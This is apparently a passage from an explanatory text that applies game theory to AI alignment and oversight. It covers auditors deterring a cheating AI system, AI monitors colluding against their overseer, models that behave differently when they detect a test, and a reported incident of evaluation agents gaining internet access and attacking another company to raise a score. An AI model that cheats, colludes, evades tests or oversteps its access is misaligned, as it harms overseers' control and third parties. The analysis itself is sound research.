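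In *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2025) train two policies against a model of people's preferences. The leader answers a prompt, and the follower sees the answer and tries to write one that people prefer. This approach can handle preferences that form a cycle. For example, suppose 40% of people rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst, 35% rank them B, C, A, and 25% rank them C, A, B. Then 65% prefer A to B, 75% prefer B to C, and 60% prefer C to A. The leader chooses A because 40% of people prefer it to the follower's best reply, compared with 35% for B and 25% for C.

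If both policies had to answer at the same time, each would choose A, B and C with probabilities of 50%, 20% and 30% in the Nash equilibrium and win half the time, so leading is a disadvantage here. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the follower sees the leader's actual answer and not just its probabilities. As Pásztor and colleagues point out, the leader then gains nothing by randomizing. In their experiments, the follower's answers consistently beat those of models trained with RLHF or toward a Nash equilibrium, while the leader did about as well as the Nash model.

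### Who leads?

The developer leads in RLHF only while the reward model stays fixed. Developers can also alternate between training the language model and refitting the reward model to its new responses. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (2026) models this process with the roles reversed, so that the algorithm that trains the language model leads and the reward model follows by adapting to the resulting data. *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (Cai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes two other training methods that make the language model the leader. A leader takes into account how the follower will respond, so a language model that leads can gain by producing responses that raise its later reward estimates. This is not possible when the reward model is fixed.

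The roles can reverse after deployment too. A model with frozen weights cheats at a fixed rate, and an auditor trying to cut costs may adapt to that rate. Suppose the system in the audit game cheats on 24% of jobs and the auditor knows this. An inspection costs the auditor 1 and prevents an expected loss of only 0.96, so the auditor never inspects. The system gets 0.24 and the auditor gets −0.96, compared with 0 and −0.2 when the auditor leads.

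A developer can also be the follower, with an outside auditor as the leader. In *Differentially Private Auditing Under Strategic Response* (2026), an auditor commits to how closely it will examine different kinds of harm and how much noise it will add to protect privacy. The developer sees these choices and shifts its safety work in response, so the remaining harm is concentrated where the audit is least able to detect it.

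### Does the commitment hold?

The value of a commitment depends on what the follower knows about it. *Governing AI Forgetting* (2026) compares announced and unannounced inspections of a company that has to remove the influence of certain data from its model, and finds that the auditor's best inspection intensity differs between the two. A training algorithm doesn't need an announcement, because it receives the reward model's scores directly. A deployed system without reliable information about the inspection rate has to estimate it from experience, which is slow. If the true rate is 20%, the auditor still has an 11% chance of inspecting none of the first ten jobs.

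The system must also believe an announcement. If it thinks there is a 50% chance that the auditor is bluffing and will never inspect, an announced rate of 20% deters it only as much as a fully believed rate of 10%. The auditor would have to announce and carry out a rate of 40% to get the deterrent effect of a believed 20%, which would double the cost of inspections.

Once the system complies, the auditor could save 0.2 per job by ending inspections. Unless something prevents this, the announcement is no more credible than the shutdown threat in the earlier game. To commit, the auditor could pay for inspections in advance or delegate them to someone else. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) notes that a separately rewarded supervisor can restore commitment but may collude with the system. The supervisor should be paid for carrying out inspections, because one paid only for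 catching cheats would have no reason to inspect a system that always complied.

The follower also may not find its best response. Training algorithms usually improve a model in small steps, so a flawed reward model may seem safe until a more powerful optimizer exploits it. And although the training algorithm maximizes reward, the model it produces may not have reward as its goal once deployed. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* therefore evaluates the policies that training produces instead of relying on the equilibrium formula. Some models do pursue scores aggressively. Formenti and colleagues cite a July 2026 incident in which agents in OpenAI's internal evaluations gained internet access and attacked another company, Hugging Face, while pursuing a higher score.

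### Commitments that depend on another player's code

A commitment can be conditional on the other player's commitment. In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz studied games in which each player submits a program that can read the other's source code before acting. A *program equilibrium* is a Nash equilibrium of such a game.

In the prisoner's dilemma about autonomous weapons, suppose each state submits CliqueBot, a program that limits if the other program's code is identical to its own and accelerates otherwise. Both states limit and get 2. A state that submitted anything else would make its rival accelerate and would get at most 1, so this is an equilibrium, although limiting is strictly dominated in the original game. However, CliqueBot is fragile, because both programs accelerate if one state's programmers add a comment to the code.

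DupocBot is more flexible. It cooperates only if it finds a proof, up to some maximum length, that the other program will cooperate with it. Andrew Critch and colleagues showed in 2022 that two copies cooperate with each other if the maximum length is large enough, even though each needs a proof about the other's search for a proof. A theorem by the logician Martin Löb explains why. It says that if a formal system can prove "if there is a proof of S, then S is true", it can also prove S. Let S be the statement that the copies cooperate. If there were a short enough proof of S, both copies would find it and cooperate. The system can therefore prove the conditional statement, and so it can prove S.

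*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) uses the proof assistant Lean to check such results. It also settles what happens when DupocBot meets CupodBot, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other program will defect. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout DupocBot's code turns it into CupodBot, and the same swap turns any proof into another of the same length. The two programs must therefore take opposite actions. DupocBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates.

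Readable code makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it, because programs that always defect are also an equilibrium. With a library of eight programs, Duclaux and colleagues found equilibria in which both players always cooperate, equilibria in which they never do, and one in which they both cooperate 11/18 of the time. When they simulated populations in which more successful programs became more common, every population ended up cooperating fully. These results assume one answer to an unsolved question about proof lengths, which affects a few of the outcomes. Under the opposite answer, 95.9% of the populations cooperated fully.

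Such cooperation can be harmful. If two AI monitors are each tempted to report the other's misconduct but both do better if neither reports, cooperating means colluding against their overseer. Duclaux and colleagues therefore study programs that have only partial information about each other. A player has *undetectable deviations* if it can always replace its program with one that looks the same to the other player but takes any action it wants. If both players have them, pure program equilibria produce only the outcomes of the original game's pure Nash equilibria, so the monitors would report each other. In experiments with the prisoner's dilemma, more transparency generally led to more cooperation. An overseer who relies on AI monitors to check each other therefore has a reason to read their code but prevent them from reading each other's.

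The same result applies to AI testing. A model that can distinguish tests from real use can deviate undetectably, so a developer who sees only its test answers cannot base the decision to deploy it on how it will behave in real use.

A neural network's weights are also much harder to interpret than these short programs, and no algorithm can predict the behavior of every program. In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) have language models write strategies as ordinary source code and revise them after reading the other player's code. This worked in several coordination games and a foraging task. But a language model's interpretation of code doesn't prove how the code will behave, so an opponent could write code that misleads the model.

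### Competing commitments

The theorem about the value of commitment assumes a single leader. In the game of chicken between two delivery robots, a robot that commits to going first gets 7 and leaves the other with 2. Each robot therefore has an incentive to commit first, and if both commit without seeing each other's choice, they crash and each gets 0.

Suppose each robot can commit to going or can wait. If both wait, they play the mixed equilibrium of the original game. If only one commits, the other sees this and yields. In the symmetric equilibrium of this larger game, each robot commits with probability 7/13. Compared with the original mixed equilibrium, the ability to commit raises the chance of a crash from 11% to 31% and lowers each robot's average payoff from about 4.67 to 3.23. In experiments by Cobben and colleagues, giving language models contracts also increased crashes in chicken.

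In 2021 Caspar Oesterheld and Conitzer proposed a way to reduce such losses without deciding who should yield. A *safe Pareto improvement* changes the instructions that players give their delegates so that no player is worse off than under the original instructions, however the delegates would have played. For example, suppose the robots' owners install brakes that turn every crash into a standoff worth 1 to each owner, but tell the robots to keep choosing as if a standoff were worth 0. The robots then make the same choices as before, but standoffs replace crashes. In the mixed equilibrium, each owner's average payoff rises from 4.67 to 4.78.

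The second instruction is essential because if the robots knew that a standoff was worth 1, each would go half the time instead of a third, and the owners' average payoff would fall to 4. Each owner also has a reason to break the agreement, since an owner whose robot always goes gets 5 on average if the other robot follows its instructions. So the owners must be able to verify each other's instructions, or use programs that follow the agreement only if the other program does too.

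## Quantal response and level-k models of imperfect reasoners

An auditor who commits to inspecting 21% of jobs deters cheating only if the system detects that cheating is worth 0.05 less than complying. Real players often miss such small differences. Two families of models describe these imperfect reasoners. In *quantal response* models, players have correct beliefs about each other but don't always choose the best action. In *level-k* models, players choose the best response to an oversimplified picture of the other players.

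### Logit quantal response equilibrium

McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, introduced an equilibrium of players who choose better actions more often, but not always, and who expect the same of others. In the usual *logit* version, player i chooses action a with probability

sᵢ(a) = exp(λuᵢ(a, s₋ᵢ)) / Σ exp(λuᵢ(b, s₋ᵢ)),

where the sum runs over all of the player's actions b. The number λ is the *precision*. At λ = 0, players choose at random. At λ = 1, a player with two actions picks the better one 73% of the time if it is better by 1, and 98% of the time if it is better by 4. Costly mistakes are therefore rarer than cheap ones, as in Rosenthal's treatment of the centipede game.

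A *quantal response equilibrium* is a strategy profile in which every player's probabilities satisfy the formula, given the other players' probabilities. McKelvey and Palfrey proved that one always exists, and that logit equilibria approach Nash equilibria as λ grows without limit. In almost every game, following the logit equilibria as λ increases from 0 leads to one particular Nash equilibrium. In the stag hunt, this is the risk-dominant equilibrium, in which both players hunt hare.

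For the audit game, let q be the probability of cheating and r the probability of inspection. The two conditions are

q = 1 / (1 + exp(−λ[1 − r(1 + P)])) and r = 1 / (1 + exp(−λ[4q − 1])).

The brackets contain the system's gain from cheating and the auditor's gain from inspecting. The table gives the solutions.

| Precision λ | Cheating, P = 4 | Cheating, P = 9 | Inspection, P = 4 | Inspection, P = 9 |
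|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| **1** | 21% | 8% | 46% | 34% |
| **5** | 20% | 16% | 26% | 13% |
| **20** | 23% | 22% | 21% | 11% |
| **Nash equilibrium** | 25% | 25% | 20% | 10% |

At λ = 1, raising the penalty from 4 to 9 cuts cheating by more than half. Undetected cheating falls from 11.4% to 5.5% of jobs, whereas in the Nash equilibrium it rises slightly. At λ = 20, the larger penalty reduces cheating by only one percentage point.

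The precision parameter λ depends on the unit of payoff, because doubling every payoff has the same effect as doubling λ. Using one λ for both players also assumes their payoffs are on comparable scales, which the other solution concepts don't require.

### Why the penalty now works

If the penalty rose to 9 and the auditor kept inspecting 46% of jobs, cheating would fall from 21% to under 3%. The auditor would then have less reason to inspect, so inspections would fall and cheating would rise again. It couldn't return all the way to 21%, because the auditor would then go back to inspecting 46% of jobs, and with the larger penalty that inspection rate would keep cheating under 3%.

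This argument depends on the auditor's mistakes, not the system's. The next table gives each player either a precision of 1 or perfect precision.

| Who makes mistakes | Cheating, P = 4 | Cheating, P = 9 | Inspection, P = 4 | Inspection, P = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Both players** | 21% | 8% | 46% | 34% |
| **Only the system** | 25% | 25% | 42% | 21% |
| **Only the auditor** | 0% | 0% | 27% | 27% |

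A perfectly precise auditor can inspect less without any fall in cheating, as in the Nash equilibrium, but an imprecise one inspects less only if cheating falls. The imprecise auditor also inspects 27% of jobs by mistake when nobody cheats, which is enough to deter a perfectly precise system at either penalty. If the penalty were 2 instead, that system would cheat on about 8% of jobs.

Experiments with people find the same kind of *own-payoff effect*, in which a change in a player's own payoffs changes its behavior even though its Nash equilibrium strategy stays the same. In a game studied by the economists Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt in 2001, one player chooses top or bottom and the other chooses left or right. The first player gets 8 for top and left, 2 for bottom and right, and 1 otherwise. The second gets 1 for either of those two combinations and 2 otherwise. In the Nash equilibrium,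 the first player chooses top half the time, however large its payoff for top and left. In the experiment, 96% of first players chose top. McKelvey and Palfrey had already applied their model to a similar experiment by Jack Ochs, as *Doing statistical game theory* notes.

Quantal response correctly predicts the direction of this effect but not its size. If both players have the same precision, the logit model predicts that at most about 85% will choose top. Experience may weaken the effect, since professional tennis and soccer players come closer to equilibrium when they choose where to serve or shoot.

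### Can quantal response explain anything?

One can derive the logit formula by adding a random error to the player's estimate of each action's payoff and letting the player choose whichever action then looks best. The model's predictions depend heavily on the error distribution. *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok, 2007) proved that with suitable errors averaging zero, a quantal response equilibrium can match any behavior in any finite game, as long as every action has positive probability. This remains true if the errors must be independent across actions or must have the same distribution for each action, but not if both restrictions apply.

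For example, suppose the auditor inspects every job and P = 4, so cheating is worth 4 less than complying. If the system overestimates the payoff from cheating by 5 on 90% of jobs and underestimates it by 45 on the rest, its errors average zero, yet it cheats on 90% of jobs. A good fit is therefore weak evidence for the model unless the researcher restricted the errors in advance.

Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018), in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, reply that researchers almost always assume errors that are independent and identically distributed. An action with a higher expected payoff must then be more likely. In the audit game with P = 4, this rules out cheating on more than half of all jobs. The system would cheat that often only if the auditor inspected less than 20% of jobs, but an auditor facing that much cheating would inspect more than half. Adding the logit formula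 and giving both players the same precision λ leaves one pair of cheating and inspection rates for each value of λ.

Haile and colleagues accept that such assumptions make the model testable, and recommend testing it on several related games with the same error distribution. The restricted versions have failed some tests. They report that the model needed a different precision for each player in one matching pennies experiment, and fit the data from another only after the researchers also allowed for risk aversion.

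### Level-k and cognitive hierarchy models

In a *level-k model*, a level-0 player doesn't reason about others and usually chooses at random. A level-1 player chooses a best response to level 0, a level-2 player to level 1, and so on. The standard example is a game in which each player picks a number from 0 to 100 and whoever is closest to two thirds of the average wins. Random choices average 50, so if we ignore the effect of a player's own number on the average, level 1 picks 2/3 × 50 ≈ 33.3, level 2 picks 22.2 and level k picks 50 × (2/3)ᵏ. As k grows, these numbers approach 0, which every player picks in the Nash equilibrium.

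*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) reports that people's first guesses cluster near 37. It also cites an experiment in which advanced language models guessed around 18. If the average is 37, the winning number is about 25, so those models reasoned further than was useful against people.

The *cognitive hierarchy model*, proposed by Colin Camerer, Teck-Hua Ho and Juin-Kuan Chong in 2004, replaces the assumption that everyone else is exactly one level lower. The share of players who use k steps of reasoning follows a Poisson distribution,

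f(k) = e^(−τ) τᵏ / k!,

where τ is the average number of steps. A player who uses k steps knows the relative shares of all the lower types but thinks nobody reasons as far as it does. Kader and Lee (2024), in *The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models*, give the example of τ = 1.5, where a two-step player thinks that 40% of the others use no steps and 60% use one. It expects an average of 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 33.3 = 40 and picks 26.7. Further reasoning makes little difference. Players who use many steps pick about 22, because they know that most others stop early.

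In the audit game, level-k reasoning leads to a cycle. Suppose level-0 systems cheat half the time and level-0 auditors inspect half the time.

| Level | System | Auditor |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | Complies | Inspects |
| **2** | Complies | Doesn't inspect |
| **3** | Cheats | Doesn't inspect |
| **4** | Cheats | Inspects |
| **5** | Complies | Inspects |

Level 5 is the same as level 1, so the pattern repeats every four levels and the choices never converge as the level rises. The table is the same for every penalty above 1, because a level-1 system assumes an even chance of inspection and complies whenever cheating has the lower expected payoff. Raising the penalty from 4 to 9 therefore deters no additional cheating.

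The cognitive hierarchy model with τ = 1.5 avoids this cycle. Every system that reasons at all complies, because enough auditors choose at random or reason only one step that cheating has a lower expected payoff than complying. Only the 22% of systems that choose at random cheat, and they do so half the time, so cheating occurs on 11% of jobs at either penalty.

These predictions depend on how level 0 is assumed to behave. If level-0 systems always comply and level-0 auditors never inspect, a level-1 system cheats instead of complying. Since no one observes level 0 directly, a researcher could choose whichever assumption fits the data. Researchers can limit this problem by studying games where the choice matters less. In the money request game, each player asks for 11 to 20 dollars and receives it, plus another 20 dollars if the request is exactly one dollar less than the other player's.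 Kader and Lee assume that level 0 asks for 20, while *General Social Agents* (2025) assumes a random request. Level 1 asks for 19 in both cases, because against a random opponent 19 earns 19 + 20/10 = 21 on average. But the choice still affects how to classify a player who always asks for 20, since that player fits level 0 perfectly under the first assumption and poorly under the second.

### Estimates for language models

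Kader and Lee asked six language models to play three games, with 100 independent responses for each condition. In the two-thirds game with 11 players, the estimated τ was 4.42 for OpenAI's o1, 4.00 for Claude 4 Sonnet with reasoning, 2.39 for GPT-4 and 0.86 for Gemini 1.5. When the target was four thirds of the average, so reasoning should move guesses up to 100, the estimate fell to 0.95 for o1 and to zero for the other five. The models may have learned the usual version from their training data. In the money request game, no model matched the estimate for people, which was just over 3.

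Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2025) combined the two approaches in *Large Language Model Strategic Reasoning Evaluation through Behavioral Game Theory*. In their model, players use different numbers of reasoning steps, and those who use more also choose more precisely. They tested 22 language models in 13 games, 30 times each, and estimated τ separately for each game.

| Estimated τ | Competitive | Cooperation | Mixed-motive | Signaling |
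|---|---|---|---|---|
| **o1** | 4.7 | 2.8 | 0.1 | 4.0 |
| **o3-mini** | 1.3 | 3.6 | 3.4 | 3.1 |
| **DeepSeek-R1** | 0.1 | 3.6 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| **GPT-4o** | 1.5 | 0.6 | 1.7 | 3.6 |

A model's depth of reasoning evidently varies between games, so one can't measure it in one game and apply the result to another. Some low estimates may reflect the player's preferences rather than its reasoning. In mixed-motive games such as the prisoner's dilemma, a fit that assumes selfish payoffs treats cooperation as a mistake even if the player cares about the other's payoff.

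The same problem affects estimates of precision. Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, fitted logit models to a bluffing game and a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In the prisoner's dilemma, the best-fitting precision (λ) was zero for every model with usable data. This would mean that the models chose at random, but about 90% of their valid choices were cooperative. The fit assigned defection a higher payoff on average, and no positive λ can explain a strong preference for the action with the lower payoff.

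In the bluffing game, players claim a number at least as high as the one they privately hold, and can challenge each other's claims. The estimated λ ranged from 0.53 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 1.11 for GPT-4o mini. But assuming that each language model bluffs at its own fixed rate predicted new choices at least as well as any of the equilibrium models. The prompt's wording also affected GPT-4o mini, which bluffed with 8% of its low numbers when the prompt described the game as a story and with 65–67% when it gave only the rules. Claude Haiku 4.5 bluffed with about 59% under both prompts.

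The first version of that study reported a profile for Kimi K2 that came almost entirely from a software error. The model ran out of tokens in 1,274 of 1,280 turns of the bluffing game, and the software recorded each empty answer as a decision not to bluff. Pechon-Elkins and Chun found the error by checking the recorded moves against the transcripts.

Models with more parameters usually fit better, so their fit needs careful interpretation. Zhao, Jain and Subramanian (2026), in *Correlated Quantal Response Equilibrium*, relax correlated equilibrium by letting players follow instructions that are slightly worse than the alternatives. They collected 201,600 one-shot decisions from six versions of GPT-5 and compared their concept with the logit model. Their concept fitted play between people better in all 12 games, and play between AI systems better overall. But it has a separate tolerance for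 each action of each player. In a game with two players and two actions each, that makes four parameters, while three are enough to describe any pattern of play. The logit model fitted human–AI play better, but the researchers had combined the two sides' choices in that data as if they were independent.

### Mixing in theory and in practice

*Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, 2026) repeated the Goeree and Holt experiment with Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and three open models. With reasoning turned on, the models chose top in 95% to 99.7% of replies when the prize for top and left was 8, close to the 96% for people.

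This resembles quantal response, but the individual replies don't. For most versions of the prompt, Gemma 4 chose top in all 40 replies. When the prize was 2, the game was symmetric, so the logit model predicts an even split at every precision. In all 1,440 of its replies as first player, Gemma 4 instead chose whichever action the prompt listed first. It chose each action 50% of the time overall only because Foster had listed each one first equally often.

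The models often worked out the equilibrium. In the sample of reasoning that Foster read, all 16 of Gemma 4's replies calculated the equilibrium probabilities and then argued for a single action. In a separate task, the models were told to choose between two letters with given probabilities. When the probabilities were unequal, Haiku and Gemini picked the more likely letter every time. An AI auditor with the same habit would never inspect a job if it were instructed to inspect a quarter of them.

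Giving the models a random number generator largely fixed this second problem. With it, their choice rates were on average within 3 percentage points of the requested probabilities, compared with errors of 15 to 19 points without it. In the game itself, Haiku and Luna used the generator for most decisions, and an opponent could not reliably exploit them. The other four either used it less or still favored certain actions, and an opponent that had learned their habits could earn 4% to 14% more than its equilibrium payoff.

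### Why temperature is not precision

A language model assigns a score to each possible next token, and the *temperature* T controls how often it picks tokens with lower scores. If "cheat" scores d higher than "comply", and these are the only options, the model cheats with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−d/T)). This has the same form as the logit formula, with 1/T in place of λ, but the two match only if d is proportional to the expected difference in payoffs. This isn't guaranteed. For example, when Gemma 4 always chose the first option, d was large although the payoffs favored neither action.

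Scaling the payoffs provides another test. If a model had a fixed precision per dollar, multiplying all the prizes by ten would have the same effect as multiplying λ by ten. In Foster's experiment, multiplying the prizes by ten changed no model's average rate by more than 4.4 percentage points. Raising the temperature pushed choices toward an even split, whether or not an even split was the equilibrium.

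In a model that reasons before answering, temperature also affects every word of the reasoning, so its effect on the final choice is hard to predict. Kader and Lee found little change in estimated reasoning between temperatures of 0.25 and 0.75. Teo tested Qwen 2.5 models at temperatures from 0.2 to 1.3 and found that their choices varied more at higher temperatures. Teo hypothesizes that these choices vary around a single level of reasoning, whereas people's choices vary because people reason to different levels. Pechon-Elkins and Chun collected all their main data at a temperature of 1 and warn that their estimates of λ reflect both the models' preferences and the sampling method.

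### Stability over repeated rounds

Quantal response usually treats mistakes in different rounds as independent. Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, tested four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters in four ten-round games. Without communication, the models switched actions between rounds 63.8% of the time on average. A player who independently chooses one of two actions with probability p switches with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most 50%. Qwen 2.5 7B switched 94.4% of the time. Most of its players alternated in every round, even in a game with a dominant action, and adding noise to a best response can't explain this pattern.

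When the players could exchange a one-sentence message before each round, the average switching rate fell to 18.9%. Messages made choices significantly more stable in 71 of the 96 combinations of model, game and story, and less stable in five. Qwen and Granite accounted for most of the improvement. *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking* (Lorè and Heydari, 2026), an earlier study of the prisoner's dilemma, likewise found that messages usually made average cooperation vary more smoothly from round to round. At a temperature of 0, the benefit depended on the model.

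Stable choices can still be hard to predict across models. Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2026), in *When Numbers Start Talking*, ran 26,880 games with GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-V3 and Mistral Large. Messages changed the results of most games, but whether they raised or lowered cooperation depended on the model.

Seeing past choices can also create patterns. When Foster showed models their previous choices and asked for an even split, five of the six switched from one choice to the next 80% to 99% of the time. All 48 of Gemma 4's ten-choice sequences contained exactly five of each letter. The overall split was right, but an opponent could often have guessed the next choice.

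Teo found too little adjustment in a ten-round game where players contribute to a shared fund. People usually contribute less over time, but the contributions of Qwen 2.5 models stayed flat or rose. Announcing the last round didn't make these models stop contributing, whereas it did make Gemini 3 Pro stop cooperating in Affonso's prisoner's dilemmas.

### When to model a capable agent as bounded

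Describing a capable agent may still require a model that allows for mistakes if the agent cannot randomize, the game is unfamiliar, or the options have similar payoffs. The agent's best strategy also depends on the other players' mistakes. For example, a perfectly rational system should comply when a careless auditor inspects 27% of jobs, although in the Nash equilibrium it would cheat on a quarter of them.

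An auditor can lower its own payoff by ignoring the system's mistakes. Suppose it commits to inspecting 21% of jobs when P = 4, but the system has a precision of 1. The system then cheats on 49% of jobs and the auditor gets −1.75, which is less than it would get by inspecting everything. The auditor does best against this system by committing to inspect about 65% of jobs, which reduces cheating to about 10% and gives the auditor −0.78.

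Relying on a system's mistakes for safety is risky, however. A system may miss a small gain from cheating in a single response but can find it through training over many thousands of jobs, which in effect raises its precision. A developer who expects a larger penalty to cut cheating from 21% to 8% should therefore repeat the calculation at higher precisions, because at λ = 20 the same penalty leaves cheating at 22%. To predict current behavior, it is better to use a model fitted to the same AI system, with the same prompt and tools, in a similar game. A safety guarantee should also hold if the system finds its best response.

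## Zero-sum results that fail in general-sum games

A game is *zero-sum* if the players' payoffs add up to zero in every outcome, so one player's gain is always the other's loss. *General-sum* games don't have this restriction. The audit game is general-sum because inspecting honest work lowers the auditor's payoff by 1 without raising the system's. Many of the best-known successes of game-playing AI are in zero-sum games, such as chess, Go and two-player poker. In zero-sum games, an equilibrium strategy protects a player who doesn't know what the opponent will do, but it usually doesn't provide this protection in general-sum games.

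### The minimax theorem

Suppose an attacker tries to leak data through code or email, and a monitor can check only one. The monitor loses 6 if data leaks through code and 2 if it leaks through email. The table shows the monitor's payoff, and the attacker's payoff is the negative of it.

| | Leak through code | Leak through email |
|---|---|---|
| **Check code** | 0 | −2 |
| **Check email** | −6 | 0 |

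If the monitor checks code with probability 3/4, it loses 1/4 × 6 = 1.5 on average when the attacker uses code and 3/4 × 2 = 1.5 when the attacker uses email. If the attacker uses code with probability 1/4, the monitor loses 1.5 on average whichever channel it checks. So the monitor can guarantee itself an average payoff of −1.5, and the attacker can prevent it from getting more.

The mathematician John von Neumann proved in 1928 that these two limits coincide in every finite two-player zero-sum game. If u(x, y) is the first player's expected payoff when the players use mixed strategies x and y, then

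max over x of [min over y of u(x, y)] = min over y of [max over x of u(x, y)] = v.

The number v is the *value* of the game. A *maximin* strategy maximizes a player's guaranteed payoff. In a two-player zero-sum game, the equilibrium strategies are exactly the maximin strategies.

All equilibria of a two-player zero-sum game give the same payoffs, v and −v, so an analyst doesn't need to choose among them. Equilibrium strategies are also *interchangeable*, meaning that two players who choose theirs from different equilibria still end up in an equilibrium. If (x, y) and (x′, y′) are both equilibria, x guarantees the first player at least v and y′ holds the first player to at most v. Neither player can then gain by deviating from (x, y′), so it is an equilibrium too.

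Equilibrium strategies are also safe, because an opponent who departs from equilibrium can't push the player's payoff below v. Announcing the probabilities in advance therefore neither hurts nor helps the player.

Finally, the strategies are easy to compute with a single linear program. The first player chooses probabilities p(s) and a number v to maximize v, subject to Σ p(s)u(s, t) ≥ v for every action t of the opponent.

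### Equilibrium strategies that don't fit together

In the earlier game between AI agents from two companies, each agent gets 2 if both use its own company's protocol, 1 if both use the other company's, and 0 if they use different ones. If each agent uses the other company's protocol, each is following a strategy from one of the game's equilibria, but the protocols don't match and both get 0. In a game like this, it makes no sense to call a single agent's strategy "the equilibrium strategy" without saying what the other agent does.

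In general-sum games, an equilibrium strategy also no longer guarantees a player its equilibrium payoff. In the equilibrium of the audit game with a penalty of 4, the auditor gets −1. If the system switches to cheating on every job, the auditor's payoff falls to −3.4, while the system's payoff stays the same. Only the auditor's maximin strategy, inspecting every job, guarantees −1.

Maximin play can also leave players with less than they could get by cooperating when their interests overlap. In the stag hunt, hunting hare guarantees 3, so two maximin players both hunt hare, although each would get 4 if they hunted stag together. Maximin strategies also may not form an equilibrium. In the protocol game, an agent maximizes its guaranteed expected payoff by using its own company's protocol with probability 1/3, which gives it 2/3 whatever the other agent does. But if both agents do this, each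 uses the other's protocol with probability 2/3, so either could raise its expected payoff to 4/3 by always using its own.

### Exploitability

Researchers often evaluate game-playing agents by *exploitability*. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) defines the exploitability of a strategy profile as the most any player could gain if only that player changed strategy. A profile with exploitability ε is an ε-equilibrium.

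In a two-player zero-sum game, exploitability limits how badly a player can do. If (x, y) has exploitability ε, the first player's payoff is at least v − ε, since otherwise it could gain more than ε by switching to a maximin strategy. The second player can lower that payoff by at most another ε, so x guarantees the first player at least v − 2ε against any opponent. With ε = 0.1, the monitor loses no more than 1.7 on average.

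In general-sum games, low exploitability doesn't imply a good outcome. In the prisoner's dilemma about autonomous weapons, mutual acceleration has an exploitability of 0 and gives each state a payoff of 1, while mutual restraint has an exploitability of 1 and gives each state a payoff of 2. Both equilibria of the stag hunt have an exploitability of 0, although one is better for everyone. Exploitability is also a poor predictor of how an agent will do with unfamiliar partners. Two agents can each have an exploitability of 0 when playing with copies of themselves, yet get a payoff of 0 when paired with each other because they learned different protocols.

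### What regret minimization achieves

*Self-play* trains an agent against copies of itself. Many self-play methods work by reducing *regret*, which is the total payoff a player would have received by playing the best single action in hindsight in every round, minus the payoff it received. An algorithm has *no regret* if its average regret per round shrinks to zero (or below) against any opponent.

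*Regret matching* is a simple algorithm of this kind. Suppose the monitor checks code in the first round and the attacker uses email. The monitor loses 2, which checking email would have saved, so its regret for not checking email is 2. In the second round the monitor checks email but the attacker uses code, so the monitor's regret for not checking code is 6. In the third round it chooses each action with probability proportional to its regret for not having chosen that action, so it checks code with probability 6/8. This happens to be the equilibrium probability, but the monitor's probabilities will keep changing.

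The players' *average* strategies do settle down. Let x̄ and ȳ be the average strategies of the monitor and the attacker, and ū the monitor's average payoff. If neither player's average regret is more than ε, then

max over x of u(x, ȳ) − ε ≤ ū ≤ min over y of u(x̄, y) + ε.

The left side holds because no fixed strategy would have earned the monitor more than ū + ε, and the right side is the same condition for the attacker. Together they imply that neither player can gain more than 2ε by deviating from (x̄, ȳ). *A Proof that Coarse Correlated Equilibrium Implies Nash Equilibrium* (2023) gives this bound. The bound applies to the average strategies, not the latest ones, so a developer who deploys the final version of an agent may deploy one that is easier to exploit.

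The argument works because ū measures both the monitor's gain and the attacker's loss. In a general-sum game, the two players' regrets involve different payoffs, so the inequalities can't be combined. What remains is a weaker result, which *Optimistic Mirror Descent Either Converges to Nash or to Strong Coarse Correlated* (2022) calls folklore: if all players use no-regret algorithms, the record of their joint play approaches the set of *coarse correlated equilibria*. A distribution p over strategy profiles is a coarse correlated equilibrium if

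Σ p(s)uᵢ(s) ≥ Σ p(s)uᵢ(tᵢ, s₋ᵢ)

for every player i and every fixed action tᵢ. In a correlated equilibrium, players can't gain by disobeying an instruction after seeing it. Here they only can't gain by deciding in advance to ignore all instructions and always play the same action.

### No regret from dominated actions

This difference allows behavior that no rational player would choose. Yannick Viossat and Andriy Zapechelnyuk pointed out in 2013 that a coarse correlated equilibrium can consist entirely of strictly dominated actions.

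For example, suppose two agents each choose protocol A or B and also choose whether to run a useless extra step. Each gets 1 if the protocols match and loses 0.1 for running the step. Skipping the step is better by 0.1 whatever the other agent does. Suppose both agents run the step every time, and both use A in odd rounds and B in even ones. Each averages 0.9. The best fixed action, using one protocol without the extra step, would match only half the time and earn 0.5. The agents therefore have no regret, even though they choose a strictly dominated action in every round.

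Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues (2026), in *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy*, construct no-regret algorithms that converge to such outcomes. Common algorithms avoid this failure. *Hedge*, for instance, gives each action a probability proportional to exp(√t × Q), where Q is the average payoff the action would have earned over the t rounds so far. After 10,000 rounds, an action that always earns 0.1 less than another is about 22,000 (e¹⁰) times less likely to be played. But this follows from how Hedge works, and a no-regret guarantee alone doesn't rule out dominated actions.

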